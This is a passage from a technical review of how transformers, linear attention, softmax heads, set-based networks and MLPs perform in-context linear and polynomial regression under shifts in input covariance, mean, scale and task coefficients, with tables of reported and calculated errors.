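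The linear theory explains why the looped model had no protection against enlarged inputs, but not why the 12-layer model did better. In that theory, separate layers would usually do worse outside the range, as in the tables above. The two models that Yang and colleagues compared contain softmax attention, normalisation and MLP blocks, all of which can change how a prediction depends on the scale of the inputs, so a theorem about linear loops doesn't tell us which model should do better.

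Yang and colleagues attribute both results to a bias of looped models towards simpler solutions. That would also fit their results on noisy labels, where the looped model had a smaller peak in error when the number of examples was close to the dimension, much like a lightly regularised model. But they didn't test this interpretation separately. They conclude that their looped model imitates an iterative method on the pretraining distribution and has not learned an algorithm that works for every input distribution.

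Other evidence from the same paper suggests that looping makes the computation more iterative. Small networks were trained to read the least-squares solution out of the model's intermediate states. In the 12-layer transformer, the solution was easiest to recover around the tenth layer and harder after that. In the looped model, it became steadily easier to recover with each loop. The looped model also needed about 20 loops to match an ordinary eight-layer transformer, and one trained with only 12 loops fell short of the 12-layer model. We would expect this kind of difference from the polynomial view, because steps chosen separately can be more efficient than equal ones.

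### Does nonlinear attention use depth differently?

Peng and colleagues study how depth helps linear and softmax attention when covariances are randomly rotated and prompts are very long. Their linear model gives each layer its own query and key matrices. If input variances fall as k^(−a) and task variances fall as k^(−b), the loss over L layers should fall as L^(−ζ) with equal steps, where ζ = (a + b − 1)/a, and as L^(−2ζ) with a freely chosen polynomial. The exponent doubles for the same reason that Chebyshev steps need order √κ layers where equal steps need order κ.

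| Input exponent a | Task exponent b | Predicted exponent, equal steps | Measured exponent | Predicted exponent, free polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.12 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.49 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.99 | 3.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 2.55 | 4.0 |

The trained models lie between the two predictions in every case. This suggests that their layers did not stay equal, although they would have under gradient flow from equal starting points, and that they did not reach the best polynomial either. Separate layers therefore improved accuracy on familiar data, but the calculations above show how they can reduce it on unfamiliar covariances.

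In the limit of infinitely many examples, some example lies arbitrarily close to the query, and a single softmax attention layer can find it and copy its label. Peng and colleagues treat regression in this limit as a matching task, and one layer solved it for every spectrum they tried. This is weak evidence about prompts of 40 examples in 20 dimensions, where usually no example is close to the query.

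Peng and colleagues also made a harder task, in which the correct output is the average label of the two examples most similar to the query. Linear attention stopped improving after one or two layers. With softmax attention, the part of the loss that depth could remove fell roughly as 1/L, where L is the number of layers, whatever the input spectrum. In their controlled model, the context stays fixed and the output is the average of the layers' separate predictions. The loss is then exactly the sum of the layers' shared error, which more layers can't reduce, and a term for their disagreement, which averaging divides by L.

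This result suggests that the data's spectrum has less effect on how much depth helps once attention is nonlinear. The comparison measures how depth helps on each spectrum and doesn't test covariate shift, so it doesn't show that softmax attention tolerates a changed covariance. Peng and colleagues call their architecture simplified and say that the mechanism may not operate in full language models.

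They also suggest that looped transformers might keep the benefits of averaging with fewer parameters, but their controlled model gives a reason to doubt this. If the context stays fixed and all layers share the same weights, every layer makes the same prediction, so the disagreement is zero and L layers do no better than one. A looped model could gain from averaging only if something differs between loops, for example if each loop updates the examples' tokens. In gradient descent, the labels change between passes, which is why a linear loop can keep improving even though its weights never change.

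## Do softmax attention and full transformers cope better?

Full transformers tolerate changes in the inputs that would make a single linear layer fail, but only within limits. Softmax attention can remove the effect of a shifted mean, and a suitable attention temperature can correct the overall scale of the inputs. Neither corrects a change in the shape of the covariance, meaning the relative variances of different directions and the correlations between coordinates.

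### GPT-2 models on enlarged inputs

Garg and colleagues scaled the inputs, whereas Zhang and colleagues scaled the covariance, so a factor of 3 in the first paper corresponds to a factor of 9 in the second. On inputs twice as large as in pretraining, the 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues had a normalised error of 0.043, compared with 6.2 for one linear self-attention layer on prompts of the same length. On inputs three times as large, the errors were 0.58 and 42, so even the transformer made more than half the error of always predicting zero.

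Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 models in 20 dimensions on prompts of 40, 70 or 100 examples. They trained some models only on identity covariance and others on a new random covariance in every prompt, then tested them with the covariance multiplied by 1, 4 and 9. The GPT-2 models coped better than a single linear layer, especially after pretraining on random covariances, but their error jumped on prompts longer than those in pretraining. Unlike a single linear layer, a GPT-2 model has many layers and nonlinearities that it can use to compute a prompt-dependent correction.

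Demir and Doğan tested the pretrained model of Garg and colleagues on covariance 3I, which makes inputs about 73% larger. Its performance fell substantially, and the error rose with prompt length over part of the range.

### Does the model run a regression algorithm?

The most detailed study of these failures is *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (Naim, Bolte and Asher, 2025). It questions the common view that a transformer learns to run a regression algorithm such as gradient descent or ordinary least squares (OLS), arguing that such a model should keep making near-perfect predictions after any change that leaves the problem exactly solvable. The paper distinguishes two abilities. A model has in-distribution in-context learning if it is accurate on functions, examples and queries like those in pretraining. It has distribution-independent in-context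 learning if it is accurate for every function in the class and every query, given any examples that determine the function. OLS has the second ability for noiseless linear functions.

Their inputs are single numbers and their functions are polynomials of degree 1 to 6, so a degree-1 label is y = a + bx. In pretraining, the inputs and the coefficients are uniform between −1 and 1. Each degree has its own decoder-only transformer with 12 layers, 8 attention heads and vectors of width 256, trained for 500,000 steps on 64 new prompts per step. Each input and its label are separate tokens, unlike in the linear layer of the earlier sections. The evaluation excludes predictions made before the prompt contains enough examples to determine the polynomial.

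The main test is a task shift rather than a covariate shift. It draws the coefficients from a wider range, between −σ and σ, and leaves the inputs unchanged. For degree 1, the normalised error is 0.00002 at σ = 1, 0.02 at σ = 2, 0.15 at σ = 3 and 0.65 at σ = 10. The other degrees behave similarly, with errors between 0.53 and 0.68 at σ = 10. Naim and colleagues call this a cliff-shaped collapse, which fits the thousandfold jump between σ = 1 and σ = 2, but the error climbs gradually after that.

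Although the inputs don't change, this test gives evidence about which algorithm the transformer runs. OLS, ridge regression and gradient descent from zero are all linear in the labels, so making the labels ten times as large makes the prediction ten times as large and leaves the normalised error the same. The single linear layer has this property too, as does kernel ridge regression, a nonlinear relative of ridge regression. With a polynomial kernel, the squared error of kernel ridge regression in the same test rose from 0.000022 at σ = 1 to 0.0023 at σ = 10. This is about the factor of 100 by which the squared labels grew, so the relative error barely changed. A transformer that ran any of these methods would show the same pattern, but the paper's transformer did not.

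A failure on enlarged inputs would be weaker evidence that a model isn't running gradient descent. Gradient descent with a fixed step size diverges when the inputs are too large, as the section on depth showed, so a model could run it and still fail. Naim and colleagues expect a model that implements such an algorithm to avoid abrupt failure under moderate changes of scale, which is true when the labels are rescaled but not when the inputs are.

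The model may have learned a sound rule but be unable to represent large labels well. To test this, the researchers divided each prompt's labels by their own scale and multiplied the prediction back afterwards. Predictions far from the pretraining range improved, but the squared error at σ = 1 rose from 0.000009 to 0.10 (0.23 after normalisation). The procedure makes the prediction proportional to the labels, so its normalised error should stay near 0.23 for every σ. The unmodified model's normalised error rises above that level between σ = 3 and σ = 4. Large labels therefore explain part of the failure, but rescaling them removed almost all of the model's precision on prompts like those it was trained on.

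### Wider pretraining ranges

The same paper also widened the pretraining range. Each model below was pretrained on inputs and coefficients between −r and r, but always tested on inputs between −1 and 1. I calculated the last column, which gives the variance of a label in pretraining.

| Pretraining range r | Squared error, σ = 1 | Squared error, σ = 10 | Label variance in pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
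| 1 | 0.000009 | 27 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.6 | 78 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.49 | 1,144 |
| 100 | 2,218 | 2,093 | 11 million |

A wider pretraining range improves predictions for large coefficients and worsens them for small ones. The model with r = 100 fails everywhere in this table, although every test prompt lies inside its pretraining range. The last column makes this error less surprising. In all four rows, the error at σ = 1 is between 0.00002 and 0.0002 of the pretraining label variance, so each model is accurate to about 1% of a typical pretraining label or better. When typical labels are in the thousands, that precision is useless for predicting labels near 1. Naim and colleagues also do not attribute the last row's results to a limit of the architecture.

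As with the single linear layer, the largest scales dominate the loss, so a low average error on such a mixture doesn't mean the model adapts to each prompt.

### Does another kind of attention help?

Naim and colleagues trained the degree-1 model again with other attention rules to find out whether softmax itself causes the failure. Linear attention removes the softmax. Temperature-scaled softmax flattens the attention weights throughout training. Sparsemax and entmax can give some tokens a weight of exactly zero, and CosFormer is a cheaper replacement for softmax. The columns give σ, the half-width of the range of test coefficients, so this table again shows the effect of changing the coefficient range, not the inputs. The entries are squared errors, and the last row is the expected error of always predicting zero, 4σ²/9.

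| Attention | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | σ = 3 | σ = 5 | σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.000009 | 0.04 | 0.62 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| Linear | 0.000009 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 3.47 | 29.71 |
| Temperature-scaled softmax | 0.000007 | 0.07 | 0.83 | 4.81 | 30.41 |
| Sparsemax | 0.0001 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 4.57 | 32.93 |
| 1.5-entmax | 0.000004 | 0.07 | 0.76 | 4.29 | 28.06 |
| CosFormer | 0.000007 | 0.05 | 0.77 | 5.56 | 37.50 |
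| Always zero (calculated) | 0.44 | 1.78 | 4.00 | 11.1 | 44.4 |

All six models are nearly perfect at σ = 1 and poor at σ = 10. I wouldn't rank them by the last column, because the softmax model's error there varied by about 2.3 between evaluation seeds, more than the gap between softmax and entmax. The order also depends on σ, since linear attention is better than softmax at σ = 5 but worse at σ = 10.

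The model in the linear-attention row is a full transformer with the softmax removed, so it isn't covered by the theoretical result that a linear layer has the same relative error at any task size. In the theoretical layer, labels enter the prediction only once, as the values that attention averages, so the prediction is proportional to them. In the transformer, each label has its own token, which can also influence the attention scores, and the other parts of the network are nonlinear. Removing the softmax therefore doesn't restore proportionality. A two-layer model with attention but no MLP blocks failed in the same way, with a squared error of 39 at σ = 10.

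The comparison does not show how these attention rules respond to a new input covariance. Two smaller experiments in the paper are useful for this question because they change the inputs.

In one of them, prompts have ten-dimensional inputs, and a small random network with one hidden layer generates the labels. The transformer's normalised error is 0.23 on prompts like those in its training. It rises to 0.79 when the labels alone are ten times as large, and to 0.77 when the inputs cover a range three times as wide. The label-generating networks have no bias terms, so tripling an input triples its label. The enlarged problem is therefore the original one in different units, and a learner that rescaled its prompt would still have an error of 0.23.

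The other experiment pretrains a degree-1 model on inputs between 0 and 1 and tests it on inputs between −1 and 0. The variance and the range of magnitudes stay the same, and only the mean changes, from 0.5 to −0.5. The model's accuracy drops sharply on the new interval. In the orthant test of Garg and colleagues, by contrast, the error was 0.004 even with a strong mean shift. The results may differ because Garg and colleagues pretrained on Gaussian inputs spread over all orthants, so each test input was of a familiar kind and only their combination was unusual, whereas every test input in the degree-1 experiment lay outside the pretraining range.

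### What the final normalisation does

Transformers usually normalise the vector from which they read the prediction. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale γ and shift β. After the division, a vector with k entries has length at most √k, so the output can't be longer than

```
‖γ‖∞ √k + ‖β‖
```

where ‖γ‖∞ is the largest entry of γ in absolute value. A continuous readout of a bounded vector is bounded too. Naim and colleagues conclude that such a model has some maximum prediction B that no prompt can exceed. It therefore can't fit any non-constant polynomial over the whole real line. Normalisation inside the layers doesn't have this effect, because residual connections carry unnormalised information past it.

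In practice, the predictions level off well before the true values do. In a degree-1 variant that used MLPs instead of linear input and output maps, the prediction settled at −0.39 for very large positive queries and at 0.15 for very large negative ones, although pretraining labels ranged from −2 to 2.

GPT-2 also normalises its final vector, which limits the size of its predictions. Because the labels grow with the inputs, its normalised error approaches 1 on very large inputs, whereas a linear layer's error grows without limit. At three times the scale, part of the transformer's advantage (0.58 against 42) may come from this limit rather than from solving the regression more accurately.

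Removing the ceiling by training without the final normalisation doesn't produce a correct rule. A model trained from scratch this way was just as accurate on familiar prompts. Its squared error was 0.63 at σ = 3, compared with 0.62 for the standard model, and 36 at σ = 10, compared with 27. Multiplying all labels in a prompt by a factor increased both models' predictions by much less than that factor.

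### How softmax removes a mean shift

Unlike linear attention, softmax approximately subtracts the mean of the inputs, as a side effect of making its weights sum to one. If z_i is the score of example i and all scores are small, then

```
softmax(z)_i  ≈  (1/M) (1 + z_i − z̄)
```

where z̄ is the average score. Demir and Doğan build their simplified softmax from this expansion. Suppose the scores are z_i = x_iᵀ B x_query, and the layer multiplies the weighted average of the labels by a number v. Its prediction is then

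```
ŷ  ≈  v ȳ  +  x_queryᵀ A (1/M) Σ y_i (x_i − x̄) ,      with A = v Bᵀ
```

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages of the prompt's inputs and labels. The second term is the linear layer's prediction with centred inputs. On a long prompt with noiseless labels, this term approaches x_queryᵀAΛ'w, where Λ' is now the true covariance of the test inputs, regardless of their mean. In the earlier 20-dimensional example, where a shifted mean made the linear layer worse than predicting zero, the centred term makes no error.

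In the orthant test, centring removes only part of the linear layer's error, because fixing the sign of a Gaussian coordinate also lowers its variance from 1 to 0.36. On long prompts, centring reduces the normalised error from 7.7 to 0.41. The remaining error comes entirely from the lower variance, since A is still the inverse of the old covariance.

The first term, vȳ, is unwanted because if the inputs have mean μ, the average label approaches w·μ, which doesn't depend on the query. Demir and Doğan make this term negligible by setting v to 1/d and multiplying B by d. But the expansion holds only for small scores, and in the 50 dimensions they simulate, these weights produce typical scores of around 350. A real softmax with the same weights would put nearly all its attention on one example. Their theorems are sound for the simplified attention, but with these weights it approximates actual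 softmax poorly.

### Two softmax heads can imitate a linear layer

*In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (He, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a better way to remove the nuisance term, which softmax layers learn during training. The paper studies a single layer with several attention heads, each with its own weights, trained on noisy linear regression from random initial weights. During training, the heads separate into a positive group, which gives more weight to examples that resemble the query, and a negative group, which gives them less. The matrices that determine the scores become nearly diagonal, with small entries, and have the same magnitude in all heads. The numbers that multiply the heads' outputs add up to almost zero.

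The expansion works because the scores are small and the outputs sum to zero. With two heads whose scores are ε x_i·x_query and −ε x_i·x_query and whose output factors are v and −v, the average label cancels, the centred terms add, and the result is one gradient step with centred inputs and step size 2vε. He and colleagues call the learned predictor debiased gradient descent and prove that it is Bayes-optimal up to a constant factor. Two heads are enough for this, but a single head can't cancel the average label and learns a less accurate method that averages the labels of examples similar to the query.

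Softmax also adapts to prompt length, because its weights sum to one for any number of examples. Linear attention needs an explicit division by the number of examples, M. If we divided by a pretraining length of 40 but supplied 80 examples, predictions would be about twice as large as intended.

The paired heads don't help much with a change of scale. For the next table, I took the small prompt from the first section and multiplied all inputs, including the query, by c. I calculated the entries directly from the softmax formula with ε = 0.1 and v = 5, which gives a step size of 1.

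| Scale of inputs (c) | Correct answer | Linear layer with A = I | Two softmax heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 8 | 48 | 39 |
| 3 | 12 | 162 | 84 |
| 10 | 40 | 6,000 | 300 |

At the original scale, the two softmax heads almost reproduce the linear layer, including its error. When the inputs are scaled up by a factor c, the linear layer's prediction grows as c³. The softmax heads' prediction grows the same way at first, but their weights can't exceed one, so each head's output stays within v times the range of the prompt's labels. For very large inputs, their prediction grows only in proportion to c, as the correct answer does, but it settles at 7.5 times that answer.

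When the pretraining inputs have unequal variances or correlated coordinates, the heads learn a preconditioned version of the same step, and the matrices that determine the scores take on the structure of the input covariance. He et al. thus find nearly the same solution as the linear theory, with information about the covariance again stored in the weights. By the same argument as for the linear layer, such a model must mispredict when test inputs have a covariance of a different shape, and longer prompts can't correct the error.

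### What tuning the temperature gains

As long as the scores are small, an attention temperature of τ divides the centred term by τ, so we can use it to shrink predictions that are too large. Demir and Doğan write the expected error as a constant plus a term in 1/τ² minus a term in 1/τ, which has a single minimum when both coefficients are positive. If pretraining uses identity covariance and the test inputs have covariance aI, with noiseless labels, the minimum for M examples is at about

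```
τ = a (1 + d/M)
```

For a = 3, d = 20 and M = 40, this gives τ = 4.5. In the limit that the researchers analyse, where M and d are both large, the normalised error is 8.5 at τ = 1 and 0.33 at the best temperature, which is below the 0.5 that the same weights give at τ = 1 without a shift. The improvement comes from the factor 1 + d/M, which supplies the shrinkage that short prompts need. The weights lack this shrinkage because they were set by a formula meant for long prompts instead of being trained.

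With noiseless labels, the best temperature is the same for every variance of the task vectors. This explains why flattening the attention didn't help the polynomial models. When Naim and colleagues raised the temperature of a trained model, its squared error at σ = 10 rose from 27 to 30 at a temperature of 2 and to 41 with nearly uniform attention. Their test changed only the coefficients, whereas adjusting the temperature corrects for the scale of the inputs.

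A user who doesn't know a can estimate a suitable temperature from the prompt without using labels. Demir and Doğan suggest dividing the average squared score between different tokens by the average score of a token with itself. For inputs with covariance aI and identity weights, these averages are a²d and ad, so the ratio is a. They call this a preliminary heuristic because its derivation is less rigorous than their main theorems.

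When the eigenvalues are unequal, a single temperature corrects only part of the error, as in the swapped-axes example. With identity covariance in pretraining and long prompts, the best temperature is tr(Λ'³)/tr(Λ'²). For test eigenvalues of 4 and 1, this is 65/17, or about 3.8, which lowers the normalised error from 7.2 to 0.11. A linear layer learns the inverse, 17/65, as its step size when pretraining covariances have these eigenvalues and random rotations. Tuning the temperature thus lets a model pretrained on identity covariance take the best single step for the new inputs.

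These calculations concern one simplified layer. On the GPT-2 model with test covariance 3I, Demir and Doğan report that tuning the temperature in all layers lowered the error and reduced its tendency to rise with longer prompts. That test changes only the overall scale of the covariance, where the theory predicts the largest gain. They also used temperature tuning to improve the language model Llama2-7B's answers to science questions whose examples had some wrong labels. This suggests that temperature can matter in practice, but wrong labels are a different shift from a changed covariance.

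### Softmax can make distant queries harder

Softmax has a cost that linear attention doesn't. If one token's score exceeds all others by a gap Δ, its weight among n tokens is at least

```
1 / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−Δ))
```

With 41 tokens and a gap of 5 between the highest attention score and the next, one token receives at least 79% of the attention. The prediction then depends on very few of the examples. Naim and colleagues measured the effective context size, defined as one divided by the sum of the squared attention weights. It equals n when attention is uniform over n tokens and 1 when one token gets all of it. As they moved the query beyond the pretraining range, the average effective context size in the first layer fell to about 1.8 tokens.

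They also prove a result for one softmax layer without normalisation, in which each input and label is a separate token. As the query x becomes very large, the layer's output approaches a straight line in x whose slope depends on the weights and the number of tokens but not on the examples. In this limit, some heads attend only to the query's own token, and others only to the smallest or largest number in the context. For y = a + bx, however, the correct slope is b, which can only be inferred from the examples. The linear layer avoids this problem because it computes its slope from the examples.

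The evidence that concentrated attention causes the failures of a full transformer is weaker. The researchers measured effective context size under a query shift, with examples from the pretraining range. They tested flatter attention under a different shift, in which the coefficients changed. Flattening the attention failed there, but that is little evidence about whether concentration matters for distant queries.

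### Which part repairs which shift?

The table collects the results for each part, taken by itself and on long prompts.

| Part of the model | Shifted mean | Changed overall scale | Changed shape of the covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired softmax heads | Repaired while scores are small | Not repaired, but very large inputs do less damage | Not repaired |
| Attention temperature | No effect of its own | Repaired if set for the test inputs | Reduced to the error of the best single step |
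| Final normalisation | Not repaired | Not repaired, but predictions stay bounded | Not repaired |

A full transformer can do more than its individual parts because its layers can combine several steps. Neither softmax nor normalisation explains why the 12-layer model of Garg and colleagues tolerated inputs doubled in scale. The experiments don't show whether it did so because short pretraining prompts had already exposed it to sample covariances with a range of eigenvalues, or because its nonlinear parts estimate the scale of the prompt.

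Changes in the shape of the covariance remain the hardest case. In Hill and colleagues' subspace experiment, GPT-2-style models did badly in directions left out of pretraining, which a change of mean or scale can't explain. The improvement Zhang and colleagues found after pretraining on random covariances is encouraging, but such a model has seen many shapes in advance, so its success may reflect that coverage as much as an ability to invert a new covariance.

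Naim and colleagues built the inverse into the architecture by combining a transformer that sees only the inputs and turns each into 16 features with an exact ridge regression on those features. The model's squared error rose from 0.0007 at σ = 1 to 0.08 at σ = 10, close to the hundredfold growth of the squared labels, so its relative accuracy barely changed. On prompts like those in training, its error was almost 80 times that of the ordinary transformer. The ridge step makes the prediction proportional to the labels, but the features still come from a trained transformer and could become unreliable under a new input covariance.

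## Do MLPs and set-based learners handle covariate shift better than transformers?

One experiment compares transformers with set-based networks on inputs from a new distribution. The transformers did better under a moderate shift, and both failed under a larger one. But the networks differed in much more than attention. Most other comparisons of transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which alternate matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinearity, don't change the input distribution.

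### Linear attention as a function of a set

The examples in a prompt are independent draws, so their order carries no information about the task vector. OLS and ridge regression use the prompt only through XᵀX and Xᵀy, which are sums over examples and so don't depend on their order. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) notes that the posterior distribution of a model's parameters doesn't depend on the order either, and shows that Deep Sets and transformers can both be invariant to it.

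Deep Sets, an architecture that Zaheer and colleagues introduced in 2017, builds in this symmetry. A network φ turns each example into a list of features, the model averages these lists, and a second network ρ processes the average. For regression, a third network ψ combines the result with the query:

```
ŷ = ψ( ρ( (1/M) Σ φ(x_i, y_i) ), x_query )
```

Swapping two examples can change GPT-2's prediction because its attention is masked. Furuya, de Hoop and Peyré (2024) point out in *Transformers are Universal In-context Learners* that attention without a mask treats its tokens as a set, so attention can also be used for set-based learning.

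The single linear attention layer is itself a set-based learner with very simple parts:

```
φ(x, y) = y x ,      ρ(z) = A z ,      ψ(u, x_query) = u · x_query
```

This layer fails on a new covariance because it averages only the products y x. If φ also outputs the matrix x xᵀ, the average includes S, the prompt's own second-moment matrix, and ρ can invert it:

```
φ(x, y) = (y x, x xᵀ) ,      ρ(b, S) = S⁻¹ b
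```

A set-based network can compute OLS by averaging y x and x xᵀ over the context examples, then multiplying the first average by the inverse of the second. This solution works whatever covariance was used in pretraining. With ten-dimensional inputs, it needs only 65 averages, ten for y x and 55 for the distinct entries of x xᵀ. A network of moderate size can therefore represent it, but training may not find it.

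### The best predictor does not depend on the input distribution

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *A Closer Look at In-Context Learning under Distribution Shifts*, first work out what an ideal model would learn. Under squared error, the best prediction is the expected label given the prompt. If the task vectors are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ, and the label noise has variance σ², this is

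```
ŷ = x_queryᵀ (XᵀX + σ² Σ⁻¹)⁻¹ Xᵀ y
```

When Σ is the identity, this is the ridge predictor from the first section. As the noise goes to zero, it becomes OLS if the examples span the input space, and otherwise it uses the shortest weight vector that fits them. For non-Gaussian task vectors with mean zero, the formula still gives the best predictor among those linear in the labels and in the query.

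The formula for the optimal prediction does not depend on the input distribution. Because Gaussian inputs can fall anywhere in space, a model that exactly minimised the pretraining loss would also be optimal on inputs with another mean or covariance. A large network can come close to this minimum, though a single linear layer can't, but the loss barely penalises errors on prompts that almost never occur in pretraining. Two models that fit the pretraining data equally well can therefore differ greatly on such prompts, and Ahuja and Lopez-Paz chose their test distributions to expose these differences.

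A "covariate shift over prompts" changes the distribution of prompts but not the distribution of the answer given the prompt. Under this definition, moving the inputs from mostly positive to negative values is a covariate shift, but adding label noise is not, because the best predictor then changes from OLS to ridge regression.

### The experiment with shifted means

The pretraining inputs were standard Gaussian in ten dimensions. The test inputs had the same identity covariance, but a mean of 2 in every coordinate, which Ahuja and Lopez-Paz call a mild shift, or 4, which they call severe. The task vectors were standard Gaussian in both pretraining and testing, and the labels had either no noise or noise of variance 1.

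The transformers used the GPT-2 architecture of Garg and colleagues, with 12 or 16 layers. The set-based networks had the form given above, with 4, 5, 10, 17 or 26 layers of 500 units. They used the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and batch normalisation between hidden layers.

On prompts like those in pretraining, the set-based networks learned in context but performed worse than the transformers, even though the set-based architecture suits the task. With a mean of 2, the transformers' predictions worsened gradually, while the set-based networks became erratic. With a mean of 4, neither kind of network showed in-context learning. A network's rank on familiar prompts did not predict its rank on shifted ones. The paper plots its results as curves without a table of errors, so the size of the transformers' advantage is hard to judge.

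A mean of 2 is a large shift for a learner that relies on second moments, although it is mild for a single coordinate, at two standard deviations. The second-moment matrix is I + μμᵀ, where μ is the vector of means. Its eigenvalue in the direction of μ rises from 1 in pretraining to 1 + 10 · 2² = 41, while the other nine stay at 1. With a mean of 4, the largest eigenvalue is 161. In pretraining prompts of 20 examples, the largest eigenvalue of S would usually be below 3. Even in the orthant test, where Garg and colleagues' transformer had an error of only 0.004, the largest eigenvalue was about 13.

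Individual inputs are also unusually long under the mild shift. Their squared length averages 50, compared with 10 in pretraining, and only about one in four million pretraining inputs has a squared length that large.

The next table compares how the same shift affects three learners. The errors were calculated for very long, noiseless prompts, not measured in the experiment.

| Learner | Normalised error, mean 0 | Normalised error, mean 2 | Normalised error, mean 4 |
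|---|---|---|---|
| OLS | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One linear attention layer, pretrained on long prompts | 0 | 1,312 | 24,245 |
| The same layer, with the prompt's mean subtracted from its examples | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The mild shift thus does severe harm, but only to learners that do not subtract the mean. Paired softmax heads roughly subtract it, so a transformer may get some of this protection from its architecture, while a set-based network has to learn to subtract the mean.

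### Learned multiplication and lost counts

A set-based network can represent OLS, but it has to learn several multiplications. The features must include products of labels with inputs and of inputs with inputs, and ψ must multiply the estimated task vector by the query. Because the estimate changes from prompt to prompt, this is a product of two variables. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz describe ψ as approximating a linear map, which is accurate only for a fixed task vector.

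ReLU networks can only approximate a product. They divide the input space into finitely many regions and compute an affine function (a linear function plus a constant) on each, as Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026) explain in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*. They can follow a curve closely over the range that pretraining covers, but far outside that range they continue in a straight line.

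As an idealised example, suppose that φ squares each coordinate exactly up to 3 and continues along the tangent beyond that. A coordinate exceeds 3 in about one of every 740 draws in pretraining, 16% of draws under the mild shift and 84% under the severe shift. The network then computes the diagonal entries of S as 4.92 instead of 5 under the mild shift, and as 15.1 instead of 17 under the severe shift.

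Nine eigenvalues of S should equal 1. Under the mild shift, the network computes them as 0.92. If everything else is exact, including the inversion, its estimate of w is about 8% too large in those nine directions. Under the severe shift, it computes them as −0.92, and the estimate has the wrong sign there. A relative error of 11% in the diagonal entries is enough to ruin the inverse, because the large eigenvalue dominates those entries.

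Attention has multiplication built in, since it computes its scores as inner products and multiplies the values by them. This might explain why the transformers did better under covariate shift, but Ahuja and Lopez-Paz did not test this explanation, and softmax and normalisation change the scale of these products.

Averaging the features also discards the number of examples, which matters when the labels are noisy. If we duplicate every example in a prompt, the average stays the same, and so does the set-based network's prediction. The prediction of ridge regression with a fixed penalty should change, because the data now count twice as much. In the small prompt with a penalty of 1, it moves from 3.21 to 3.56. Shreshtth and colleagues recommend summing the features instead, because a sum preserves the number of examples. Discarding the number of examples can't explain the gap on noiseless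 prompts, where the best predictor doesn't depend on it.

### Plain MLPs on regression

An ordinary MLP receives the whole prompt as one long vector, with no built-in symmetry between examples, so it must learn that all 40,320 orderings of eight examples have the same answer. Tong and Pehlevan (2024), in *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks*, nevertheless found that MLPs can match transformers given the same training compute. They also tested an MLP-Mixer, which has no attention and alternates between mixing the entries within each token and mixing information across tokens.

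The standard regression task had eight examples in eight dimensions, with noise of variance 0.05. With enough computation, the transformer, the plain MLP and the Mixer all came close to the error of the best ridge regression. The transformer did somewhat better when computation was limited. The plain MLP's performance depended strongly on prompt length, and it failed to learn in context with more than 26 examples. The Mixer stayed near the optimum even on very long prompts, so doing well on them does not require attention.

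The inputs in all of these regression tests are standard Gaussian in both training and testing, so the input covariance never changes. The only shift is in the tasks. In some runs, Tong and Pehlevan trained on a fixed pool of task vectors and tested on new ones. All three architectures learned the pool itself when it was small and a general solution when it was large. The transformer switched to the general solution at a somewhat smaller pool size than the others.

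The same paper does change the inputs in tasks that require comparing points. In one, the model saw five points evenly spaced on a circle and had to find the one closest to a query. All training circles had radius 1. When the radius changed at test time, the MLP still did well, but the transformer quickly got worse. In another task, five of six points came from one Gaussian cluster, and the model had to identify the sixth, which was moved a distance of 5 from its original position during training. At larger distances, the MLP kept perfect accuracy while the transformer's accuracy fell. The transformer's score for the odd point levelled off as the distance grew, as we would expect, because the transformer normalises its final vector before computing the scores.

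There is reason to expect MLPs to handle enlarged inputs well. If a ReLU network has no bias terms (the constants a layer adds before its activation function), multiplying its whole input vector by a positive c multiplies its output by c. In noiseless regression, enlarging every input by c also multiplies the labels and the correct answer by c, so the network's normalised error would be the same at every scale.

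The MLPs in the paper have bias terms, but these matter less as the inputs grow, so the MLPs' normalised error should level off at some constant, which could be large. The error of the linear attention layer grows as c⁴, while that of GPT-2 approaches 1. This argument applies only to changes of scale, not to a new mean or a change in the relative variances of different directions.

### DeepOSets and label noise

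*DeepOSets* (Chiu, Hong and Braga-Neto, 2024) combines Deep Sets with an architecture that computes one vector from the examples and another from the query, then predicts their inner product. The final multiplication is therefore exact, unlike in the set-based networks above. In one variant, φ processes pairs of examples, so examples interact before the averaging. Chiu and colleagues compare *DeepOSets* with the transformer of Garg and colleagues, for which they count 22 million parameters, although Garg and colleagues reported 9.5 million.

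Every model trained on noiseless labels, and the tests varied the noise and the number of examples. The inputs and the query came from a standard Gaussian in all the regression tests, so this work also contains no covariate shift. The table gives the models' squared errors with six examples per prompt. The last column is a calculation of the expected error between the noiseless answer and a constant prediction of zero.

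| Input dimension | Noise variance | Transformer | DeepOSets | DeepOSets with pairs | Always zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 | 0.0027 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 6.7 | 1.1 | 0.96 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.075 | 1.64 | 0.52 | 5 |
| 5 | 0.2 | 1.50 | 1.61 | 0.67 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 31.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 | 5 |

Chiu and colleagues conclude that DeepOSets is more robust to noise, but at a noise variance of 2 its errors are about as large as if it ignored the prompt. The noise test in five dimensions also penalises models for imitating OLS, the best predictor for the noiseless training prompts. Six noisy examples barely determine five coefficients, and the expected error of OLS there is infinite. Imitating OLS doesn't explain the transformer's error of 6.7 in one dimension, where the expected error of OLS would be about 0.5.

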